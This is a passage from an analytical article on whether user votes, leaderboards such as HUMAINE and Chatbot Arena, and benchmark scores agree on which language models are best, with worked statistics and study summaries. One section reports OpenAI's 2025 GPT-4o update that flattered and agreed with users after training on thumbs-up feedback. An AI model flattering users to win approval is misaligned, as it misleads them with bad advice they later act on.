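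The researchers recruited 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. One person could belong to several, such as Americans aged 18 to 34, Hispanic Americans and Democrats. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. With 28 models, that comes to about 160 appearances per model in each group, which gives each win rate a standard error of about four percentage points. Separate rankings based on these raw win rates would therefore contain many differences due to chance.

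Petrova and colleagues therefore analysed all the votes together with a hierarchical model, which estimates overall strengths and group differences at the same time. For a given voter, the advantage of model A over model B is

η = (θ(A) − θ(B)) + (d(A) − d(B)) / √3

Here θ is a model's general strength, and d is the sum of its adjustments for the voter's age group, ethnicity and politics. The division by √3 keeps three adjustments together on the same scale as one. The outcome probabilities are

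P(A wins) = exp(η) / (exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν)

where ν reflects how often people declare a tie. With η = 0.2 and ν = 0.22, A wins 54% of the time, B wins 36%, and 10% are ties.

The step that separates group effects from noise is called partial pooling. The software doesn't accept a group's raw result as it stands, but pulls it towards the average of all groups. How far it pulls depends on a number τ, which measures how much groups of that kind generally differ and which the software estimates from the votes. In a simplified version,

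adjustment = raw difference × τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the raw difference. Suppose a model scores 0.3 higher among people over 55 than on average, with a standard error of 0.2. If age groups generally differ little and τ is 0.1, the adjustment is only 0.06. If they generally differ a lot and τ is 0.3, it is 0.21. The same raw difference thus counts for more when other models also show differences between age groups. Because each voter has an age, an ethnicity and a political affiliation, the software can also work out which of them best accounts for a pattern. Finally, it weights the groups to match census figures.

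The analysis assumed from the start that τ is probably small. Under that assumption, τ averages 1/12, at which a typical adjustment would change a model's win rate against an equally matched opponent by about two percentage points. The assumption shrinks the estimated differences between groups, so those that remain in the results appear despite it.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age made the most difference to the rankings. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The groups were similar in size, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain why age stands out, although partial pooling removes less noise where the estimated differences between groups are larger.

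Gemini's overall lead has much better support than a lead on every quality. The paper's results section puts Gemini first on all four qualities, but its discussion section puts DeepSeek V3 first on communication style. *HUMAINE* (2025), the project's first release, with 27 models, gave xAI's Grok-3 a slight edge on trust. According to VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing*, which covers a later round, Gemini 2.5 Pro had ranked first for trust only 16% of the time. The lead on trust means little anyway, since 65% of those comparisons were ties.

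### How large is a shift of 2.8 places?

If the age groups had ranked 28 models at random, their rankings would have differed from the overall ranking by an average of 9.3 places. A typical shift of 2.8 places corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.9, so younger and older people rank the models very similarly. The correlation for individual Arena users is much lower, at 0.43. Individuals may disagree more than groups do, since differences within a group average out, but their rankings also contain far more noise.

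Many of the shifts probably occur among models of almost equal strength. Petrova and colleagues note that many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, but they don't report how much of the 2.8-place shift comes from these models. In July 2026, Bhatia reported in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra ranked 27th of 54 models on a later version of the leaderboard, and GPT-5.2 Chat ranked 11th. Terra was still expected to win 43% of comparisons between the two, so each place between them corresponded to an average of less than half a percentage point in expected win rate. Places on the earlier board of 28 models were further apart, perhaps twice as far, but a shift of 2.8 places would still have changed the expected win rate by only two or three percentage points.

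Bhatia also warns that about 1,100 comparisons are enough to place a new model in a tier but not at an exact rank, and describes Terra's position as "somewhere in the twenties". Moving three places within such a range may mean nothing. Scale AI's leaderboard reduces this problem by giving each model a rank of one plus the number of rivals clearly ahead of it. In September 2025, four models shared third place. If HUMAINE used this rule for every age group, a shift in rank would be much more likely to reflect a real difference.

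One shift affects the top of the table. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans over 55 and tenth among Britons over 55. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in the older groups of both countries. This is a ranking reversal between real groups of people, which the middle claim requires. However, the paper gives only the ranks, not the probability that young Americans really do prefer Magistral to Gemini, which the hierarchical model can supply. The project's first release had reported that age differences were too small to fundamentally alter the top of the ranking. Participants also chose their own topics, so the age differences may come partly from what people talk about.

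All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants. Prolific sells access to study participants, so it benefits if AI companies believe they need votes from a representative range of people. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but an independent analysis of the public data would be useful. The panel also has biases. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a Prolific sample with a nationally representative one. The Prolific sample matched the census closely on age and sex, but its members were more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. HUMAINE's weighting can correct for politics but not for education or experience with AI. People over 55 who take paid online studies may be particularly unlike others of their age.

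### Individuals within a group

HUMAINE's hierarchical model has no term for the individual, so it treats two people of the same age, ethnicity, politics and country as interchangeable. In June 2026, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* examined whether knowing more about a person helps predict their votes. By then the project had collected 50,769 votes with a clear winner and covered 51 models.

Prolific's software could predict the winner about 66% of the time from the content of a conversation. Adding a participant's profile or earlier judgements made almost no difference. The wrong predictions might reflect personal taste that the software failed to detect, or people might choose differently if they saw the same replies again. Prolific acknowledges that only a test–retest study can distinguish between these explanations, and it hasn't run one.

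People did differ consistently in how they decide. In some votes the winner was better on nearly every quality, in others one or two qualities decided the vote, and in about 17% the participant preferred one model overall but rated the other higher on some quality. Someone who had shown one of these patterns once was 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again. A person's history also helped predict whether they would choose a winner or declare a tie. The company found little sign that these habits change which model people choose.

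Age, country, education and ethnicity explain only about 1% of these habits. That figure does not measure how much demographics explain model preferences. Prolific argues that demographic effects on individual votes are also tiny, but that small average differences can still move a model several places when nearby models have almost the same score. In the same report, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher in the UK.

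People may prefer different models even though the attempt to predict their individual choices failed. Only 2,386 participants had made five or more comparisons, usually between different pairs of models. Such short records are weak evidence of whether someone would consistently choose Gemini over Magistral.

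## When do users' ratings mislead about quality?

When a benchmark and a user disagree about which model is better, the user may be wrong. A novice might have a good reason to prefer a model, such as explanations that are easier to follow, or might be misled by faulty code that looks convincing, in which case the benchmark's choice would serve them better. The vote is the same either way, so a ranking reversal between novices and experts could reflect different tastes or only a difference in how well the two groups spot errors.

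Researchers have looked for mistakes in what users expect of a model, how much time they think it saves them, and which replies they vote for.

### Ratings that follow a model's reputation

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Before starting, each person saw a page describing a model from the same company, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of participants, the page described the model they would use. For another third it described a weaker one, and for the rest a stronger one, so someone in the last group could read about GPT-5 and then use GPT-3.5.

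Participants used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and make up funny phrases from sets of letters. They rated the model before and after the session. The table shows the average ratings before anyone had used it.

| Page described | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The real model | 4.05 | 5.33 |
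| A weaker model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. After the three tasks it had narrowed but not closed. The paper's main text gives no significance test for the remaining gap, but the study's design makes any such gap more striking. Because a company's best model can't be oversold or its weakest undersold, two-thirds of the people who had read about a stronger model than the one they used had the weakest of the three. Their group still gave higher ratings than the group that had read about a weaker model, most of whom had the best one.

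GPT-5 scored the finished pictures, messages and phrases. The scores rose with the strength of the real model (β = 0.44), but the descriptions had no clear effect on them (β = 0.14, p = 0.28). β is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation or step of the predictor.

Morabito and colleagues then asked what predicted the change in each person's ratings between the start and the end of the session.

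| Predictor | β for usefulness | β for intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in the user's own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

They conclude that users' ratings reflect a model's description more than its performance. The figures support a narrower conclusion, because they measure changes in ratings, not the ratings themselves. Someone who expects an excellent model, gets excellent results and gives top marks both times has a change of zero, even though the rating matches the performance. The link between rating changes and met expectations is also almost true by definition, since someone who finds the model better than expected will naturally rate it higher than before. A better check would compare the final ratings with the quality of the work.

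The quality scores were also noisy. GPT-5's scores correlated with human raters' at only 0.30, about as weakly as the human raters' scores correlated with each other. Noise like this makes real relationships look weaker. If the reliability of the scores is about 0.3, the 0.11 correlation for intelligence would be nearly twice as large with a perfect measure. Participants also had little basis for their ratings, because they filled in the last survey without knowing how their work would score or what another model would have produced.

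### Expectations and blind votes

Morabito and colleagues give weak support for extending their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. They propose hiding the models' identities, which Arena already does until after the vote. Arena voters also compare two replies to the same prompt, while the people in the experiment saw only one model. As the researchers point out, reputation can still influence a blind vote if the voter recognises a model from its style, but their experiment didn't test this.

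Some blind votes make it easier to guess which model wrote which answer. Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government, also hides the models' names until the visitor votes. But Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) report in *What Wins a Vote?* that in 19% of the votes with a clear winner, the visitor had chosen which two models to compare. These visitors knew both names and only had to work out which was which.

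The experiment applies more directly to vibe-testing, product reviews and satisfaction surveys, where people know what they are using. High benchmark scores raise expectations, which may be one reason people surveyed by Itzhak and colleagues felt that some models were worse than their scores.

### Programmers' preferences and their speed

In programming, researchers can compare people's preferences with how fast they work. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 programmers, most of them students, solve as many short tasks as they could in 35 minutes. Some had no AI help, and the others used one of seven models, either as a chatbot or as an autocomplete tool that suggested code as they typed. The models are now very old, but few later studies have compared benchmark scores, preferences and productivity in one experiment.

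The table lists three types of model from the lowest benchmark score to the highest. It combines the chat and autocomplete versions, except in the rows for accepted suggestions and copied replies.

| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task, compared with no AI | +10 seconds | −64 seconds | −78 seconds |
| Autocomplete suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat replies from which users copied code | 29% | 27% | 35% |
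| Helpfulness (1–10) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

Higher-scoring models tended to save more time, but not in proportion to their scores. As a chatbot, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on the HumanEval benchmark, and its users were 23% faster (95% confidence interval 3% to 39%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, yet its users were only 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o, which the researchers added later, saved no more time than GPT-3.5. No model clearly increased the number of tasks people finished.

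Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't match their performance. The mismatch comes entirely from CodeLlama-34b, which people liked least although they worked faster with it than with CodeLlama-7b. The other two pairs of models have the same order by speed and preference, so Kendall's rank correlation is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. The differences between the two CodeLlama models in accepted suggestions and copied replies could also be due to chance.

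The people who disliked CodeLlama-34b may not have been mistaken. More than half of the comments on its autocomplete version were complaints that it ignored the context, for example by suggesting code in the wrong programming language. Its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. A programmer can reasonably dislike waiting even if the delays add little time overall.

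The researchers also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the programmer's code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. These survival rates fit the time savings better than the acceptance rates do. CodeLlama-34b's higher survival rate may be partly because people accepted few of its suggestions, presumably the best ones.

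### Do people know how much AI helps them?

The clearest evidence of a mistaken judgement comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

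That result applies to the tools of early 2025. In February 2026, METR (2026) published estimates from a second experiment with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

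People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at between 1.4 and 2 times. This may be because people use AI for quick extras, such as an interactive chart, that would take many hours without it but add little to a project. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier study, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

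*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) shows the same pattern across 167 results on coding assistants and productivity. Of the results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures such as time or code changes. The two sets come from different studies and often measure different things. Questionnaire wording may also skew the results. Someone who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that their productivity stayed the same or that it fell, and a researcher can't tell which.

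Coding assistants probably speed up many developers now, but developers probably still overestimate by how much. The size of the error with current tools is unknown. In May 2026, METR knew of only one study that had compared people's estimates with measurements of the same quantity for the same people, its own from early 2025. Overestimating the speedup also doesn't show that people choose the wrong model, since someone can overestimate the help from two models by the same amount and still know which one helps more.

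### When the benchmark is a poor guide

The objection that users are mistaken also assumes that higher-scoring models give them better results. Hua (2026) tested this assumption in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, using a US export control order that cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June 2026. Most Fable 5 users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair tasks.

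Hua, a Harvard researcher, followed 297 of these developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Hua measured the share of their proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days. After allowing for trends among 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, this share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary model upgrades, the share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

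One explanation is that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model can already do. In that case, a developer who prefers the lower-scoring model for its speed or style loses nothing. But the share of changes that go through can hide real differences, because it was already over 90% before Fable 5's release and had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 changes, developers had approved 95% themselves. As Hua notes, this shows that they considered the work done, not that the code was good. The share is therefore closer to another user rating than to an independent measure of quality.

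### Length, formatting and selective testing

Blind voters may still reward a reply for its looks. In 2024, Arena's researchers noticed that some small models ranked surprisingly high, and they suspected that long, neatly formatted replies were winning votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the adjustment they made, called style control. It adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

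P(A beats B) = exp(a − b + gz) / (1 + exp(a − b + gz))

Here a and b are the models' strength scores, z is the difference in style between the two replies, and g measures how strongly that difference affects votes. For length, z is the difference in length divided by the total length of both replies. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02, and replies of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. Headings, lists and bold text have their own terms.

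Suppose two models are equally strong, but A writes longer replies, so the length term gz is typically 0.3. A will win about 57% of the votes, and the ordinary formula will rank it higher. The software can separate length from strength because the difference in length varies between conversations. If A wins mainly when its reply is much longer, the software counts those wins as an effect of length and rates the two models equally.

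The adjustment for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Of these factors, length mattered most. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025. Scale AI also adjusts its leaderboard for length and formatting, as well as for loading time.

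Zilinskas and colleagues measured such effects in 137,293 French votes on 116 models. When they put all their measures of style in one statistical model, a reply with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. For two equally strong models, that raises the chance from 50% to about 52.6%. A more varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17% and greater length by 8%. These advantages are small, but many models are close together, and the full adjustment for style moved 36 of the 116 by at least ten places in the ranking.

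It is much less clear that the adjusted ranking is better. The unadjusted French ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.70, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.64. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with each of six other benchmarks, although none of these changes is statistically clear. If formatting only misled voters, removing its effect should have brought the ranking closer to the benchmarks.

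Good formatting may be part of a good answer. Code blocks were associated with more wins on coding tasks and fewer on writing tasks, as one would expect if voters liked them where they were useful. However, bold text was associated with only 3% higher odds of winning in conversations with several messages, compared with 16% after a single message, perhaps because voters in the longer conversations read more closely. But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways. Showing voters the same content with different formatting would settle the matter.

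A leaderboard can mislead even when every vote is sound, if companies choose which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies privately tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only selected scores. The researchers learned of the practice after asking the organisers why their own model appeared so rarely, according to a quotation from them on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. If a company tests ten equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

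### Flattery

People may also prefer replies that praise or agree with them. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to the number of emoji and to a reply's tone, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Controlling for tone can't fully correct for flattery, because a calm reply that endorses a bad business plan would count as neutral, while a cheerful reply that points out the plan's flaws would count as positive. LMArena also acknowledges that positive tone and good answers may go together.

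The best-known case of flattery winning users' approval is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which agreed with users and praised their ideas so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, the automatic tests looked good and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

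The episode shows that favourable reactions from many users can mislead about quality. Users give a thumbs-up based on how a reply feels when they read it, but bad advice does harm later, when they act on it. One case doesn't show that expert testers are generally right, because it can't tell us how often their unease proves unfounded.

### Separating taste from error

Clarity, tone and ease of use are part of quality for the person using the model, so ratings that reflect them are not necessarily biased. In the Oxford medical trial, people often failed to identify the right condition even after the model had mentioned it, so a clearer reply might have helped them more than a more knowledgeable one. The ISO standards likewise count satisfaction and efficiency as part of quality in use. A ranking that removes the effect of style is useful for comparing models on content, but a person who finds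 well-organised replies easier to use may be better served by the unadjusted ranking.

Researchers could distinguish taste from error by testing whether users' preferences change once they learn the outcome. Users would first choose between two unlabeled replies. The researchers would then find out how each reply worked in practice, for example whether the code still ran a week later or how long the task took. They would show these results to a random half of the users and ask everyone to choose again.

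Suppose that all the users first preferred model Y. When they choose again, 80% of those given no new information stay with Y, compared with 50% of those who have seen the outcomes. A fifth of users therefore change their minds even without new information. The 30-point gap between the groups is the share of preferences that depended on a wrong belief about the results. The 50% who still choose Y after seeing the outcomes know its drawbacks, so their preference is a matter of taste.

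The results should cover many tasks, because a good reply can lead to a bad result by chance. The choice of outcome also matters, because people who see only the time saved may start to judge replies by speed alone. Some requests, such as one for a bedtime story, have no outcome apart from whether the user enjoyed the reply.

METR's developers offer a rough example. After METR published the 19% slowdown in July 2025, more developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. One who had taken part in the first study wrote, "I really like using AI!" Another developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The developers may have been wrong about their speed in early 2025, but they may have preferred AI as much for the effort it saved as for the time. The refusals may also have had other causes, because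 the tools had improved, the pay was lower than in the first study and the developers may have thought the old result no longer applied.

The same test could be used when two groups rank models X and Y in opposite orders. If novices still prefer Y and developers still prefer X after seeing the outcomes, each group is better off with the model it prefers. If the novices switch to X, they needed better information about the two models rather than a separate leaderboard.

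## How well do benchmark scores predict users' preferences?

Someone choosing a model usually has benchmark scores but no results from the people who will use it. The scores would be enough if they and users' preferences both depended mainly on a single general capability that makes a model better at almost everything.

There is a good case that benchmark scores and users' votes both largely reflect a model's general capability. A model that understands requests better and makes fewer mistakes should solve more test problems and also write replies that people prefer. Scores on quite different benchmarks tend to rise together, and votes rise with them to some extent. Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the French ranking and an index built from many benchmarks. Both measures are imperfect, so their correlation would be below 1 even if they reflected the same capability.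 If benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.9 with general capability and votes have one of 0.8, and the two share nothing else, their correlation with each other is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The remaining disagreement could come from random variation and from minor influences such as formatting.

### One factor behind many benchmarks

To look for a general capability, researchers arrange scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and put all the columns on the same scale. In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Factor analysis is similar but separates out the variation unique to each benchmark.

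If k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with each other, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For 12 unrelated benchmarks, the first component would capture 1/12, or 8%, of the variation in scores. If r is 0.79, it would capture 81%. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found a similar share, 79%, in scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79 across the 96 models and settings with scores on all 12. The general factor is therefore largely another way of saying that benchmark scores rise together, and it doesn't explain why they do.

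Other analyses also find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the share at 90% for models from 2019 to 2025 on five core benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI found a share of only about half in the more varied data behind its own index of 39 benchmarks. The share depends on which benchmarks and models the analysis includes.

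Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also describes the second component. Models score high on it if they are good at operating software and carrying out long tasks but comparatively weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant, but it matches what Anthropic was known to be working on.

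Epoch AI uses Claudiness to distinguish two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have a single ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both worlds produce much the same benchmark table, but in a contingent world a company can raise its benchmark scores without making its model more pleasant or useful to talk to. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world.

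Comparing models released at different times also inflates the agreement because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. That factor explained 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and 59.6% after Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, although the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no drop. The part of the factor that tracks release date doesn't help a buyer choose between two models released in the same month.

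The findings above concern only how benchmarks relate to each other. To show that the same factor drives users' preferences, researchers have to compare benchmark scores with people's judgements.

### Four Llama models and 2,104 annotators

The most direct attempt to answer this question is *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid 2,104 people to compare replies from GPT-3.5 with those from Meta's Llama 2 chat model in four sizes, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The comparisons covered 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people rated each pair of replies from 1 (strongly prefer Llama) to 7 (strongly prefer GPT-3.5), and the researchers averaged their ratings.

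Each model had 55 human scores, for categories such as factual questions, writing and code. The researchers correlated these with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks. Most of the human scores rose with most of the benchmark scores. Some of the best predictors were parts of MMLU, including its questions on nutrition and sociology.

Ratings in five kinds of human evaluation did not generally rise with benchmark scores. Ratings for safety and for two kinds of prompt meant to draw out dishonest or harmful replies tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to manipulate, or that the safety benchmarks are poor. Ratings for open question answering and language assistance, such as making a sentence friendlier, were unrelated to most of the benchmarks.

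Four models are very few for such conclusions. They can be ranked in only 24 orders, so two unrelated measures have a one in 24 chance of ranking them identically. With 160 benchmark scores and 55 human scores there are 8,800 pairs, and about 370 of them would agree perfectly if every order were random. Most of the correlations were high, which chance can't explain but model size can. The four models come from one family and differ mainly in size, so any two measures that improve with size will correlate. The study shows that people preferred larger Llamas, which also did better on tests. It can't show whether benchmark scores would predict which of two equally large models from different companies people prefer.

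Two further results are less informative than they look. Schaeffer and colleagues found that three dimensions account for all the correlations, but data from four models can never yield more than three. They also predicted each model's human scores closely from its benchmark scores, but the formula had about 150 inputs and was fitted to only the other three models. For the two middle-sized models, a guess between the scores of a smaller and a larger model would also have been close. The researchers warn against reading too much into these predictions.

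Averaging the ratings also removed any disagreement between raters, so even a perfect correlation would have shown only that benchmarks predict raters' average preference.

### An index and a leaderboard in November 2026

Current rankings are a harder test because they include rival models from several companies. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks. In the version introduced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter. Arena's text leaderboard, for everyday chat, covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes on 22 November.

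On 17 November, the index ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with 65 points and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Five days later, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first and Fable eighth, with no OpenAI model in the top 15. GPT-6.2 Astra had come out only days before and may not have had enough votes to be ranked, but the earlier GPT-6 Astra had been on the leaderboard since September, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

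The table gives the positions of seven models on both lists. The index figures for the last three date from October. Artificial Analysis described Gemini 4 Neon as a small improvement on Carbon. The Arena positions of the two Chinese models, Kimi and GLM, come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the leaderboard by the Chinese news site IT之家.

| Model | Index score | Order on the index | Place on Arena | Order on Arena |
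|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | slightly above Carbon | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 6 | 29 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | below 46 | 7 | 30 | 7 |

Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists is 0.46 for all seven models (1 − 180/336, because the squared differences in rank add up to 30). The same five models lead both lists, but among those five alone, the correlation is −0.5 (1 − 180/120). The correlation for all seven is positive only because the two Chinese models are at the bottom of both lists.

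Adding GPT-6 Astra, which scores 57 on the index and ranks somewhere below 15th on Arena, changes the correlations little. They become −0.09 for the top six models and between 0.43 and 0.55 for all eight, depending on whether voters rank Astra above or below the two Chinese models.

The index was of little use for predicting the order of the leading models on Arena that week, but a correlation of −0.5 doesn't mean that voters dislike high-scoring models. Five models in random order would produce a correlation that low or lower more than a fifth of the time. The Arena scores are also close together. Fable is five points behind Opus 5.5, and IT之家 reported that a model with 27,000 votes had a margin of error of about five points in September. If Fable and Opus 5.5 changed places, the correlation among the five would be −0.2. Artificial Analysis also ran Opus 5.5 at its maximum effort, while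 Arena's entry uses a lower setting.

Picking the wrong model would have mattered little to the average voter. Carbon led Fable by 25 points on Arena, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 54% of their comparisons, excluding ties. Carbon led Argon by ten points on the index, a large gap there, but by only seven on Arena, which corresponds to a 51% win rate.

The date of the data also matters. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) lists Carbon first on both lists in data up to 10 November, before Artificial Analysis and Arena had ranked the new Fable. Even then, OpenAI's models did better on standard tests than in people's votes. Newer models also don't always do better in votes than older ones. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5 was third on an earlier version of the index in September. In November, it was outside Arena's top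 15, while the older Opus 4.6 was seventh.

Benchmark indexes can also rank different models first if they contain different tasks or weight them differently, even when no user preferences are involved. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but reports that the model is bad at software engineering.

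### How a good predictor can fail at the top

A benchmark can predict preferences well across a wide range of models but still be nearly useless for choosing between two leading ones. Suppose benchmark scores and preference scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is r, a model's preference score equals r times its benchmark score plus a remainder with a variance of 1 − r². The remainder represents everything people like or dislike about the model that the benchmark doesn't measure.

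Now take two models whose benchmark scores differ by d. The benchmark predicts a gap of rd in preference, but the difference between the two remainders has a variance of 2(1 − r²) and can outweigh it. The probability that people prefer the model with the higher benchmark score is

Φ(rd / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the given value. The table gives the result for the correlation in the French votes, 0.72, and for a much better benchmark with a correlation of 0.9.

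| Gap in benchmark scores | Correlation 0.72 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 93% | 99.8% |
| 1 standard deviation | 77% | 93% |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 53% | 56% |

When two models' benchmark scores differ by two standard deviations, the higher-scoring model is almost always the one users prefer, but at a gap of 0.1 standard deviations the benchmark predicts their preference barely better than a coin toss. If the standard deviation were ten points, a gap of 0.1 would be one point, as between Carbon and Opus 5.5. These estimates assume that the remainders vary as much among leading models as among the rest. If they vary less, the benchmark will predict preferences better than the table suggests. Benchmark scores also have errors of their own, and *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) warns that combined leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement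 noise.

The same arithmetic applies to the claim that one quality drives both benchmark scores and user preferences. That quality could explain the difference between a 2023 model and a 2026 model. Other factors could still decide the choice between two 2026 models, and people making that choice seldom consider a model from 2023.

### Tasks that benchmarks leave out

Those other things may be tasks that the benchmark doesn't include. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025), Miller and Tang sorted common uses of language models into six kinds, starting from a survey of Danish workers and then checking the categories against four million prompts sent to Claude. The 100 most frequent work tasks made up just over half of those prompts. Miller and Tang labelled each of these tasks by hand, often with more than one kind of use, and looked for benchmarks that test each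 kind.

| Kind of use | Share of use in the 100 tasks | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65% | Several |
| Reviewing work | 59% | None in wide use |
| Writing and generating ideas | 26% | Two |
| Finding information | 17% | Several |
| Summarising | 17% | Few |
| Structuring data | 4% | None in wide use |

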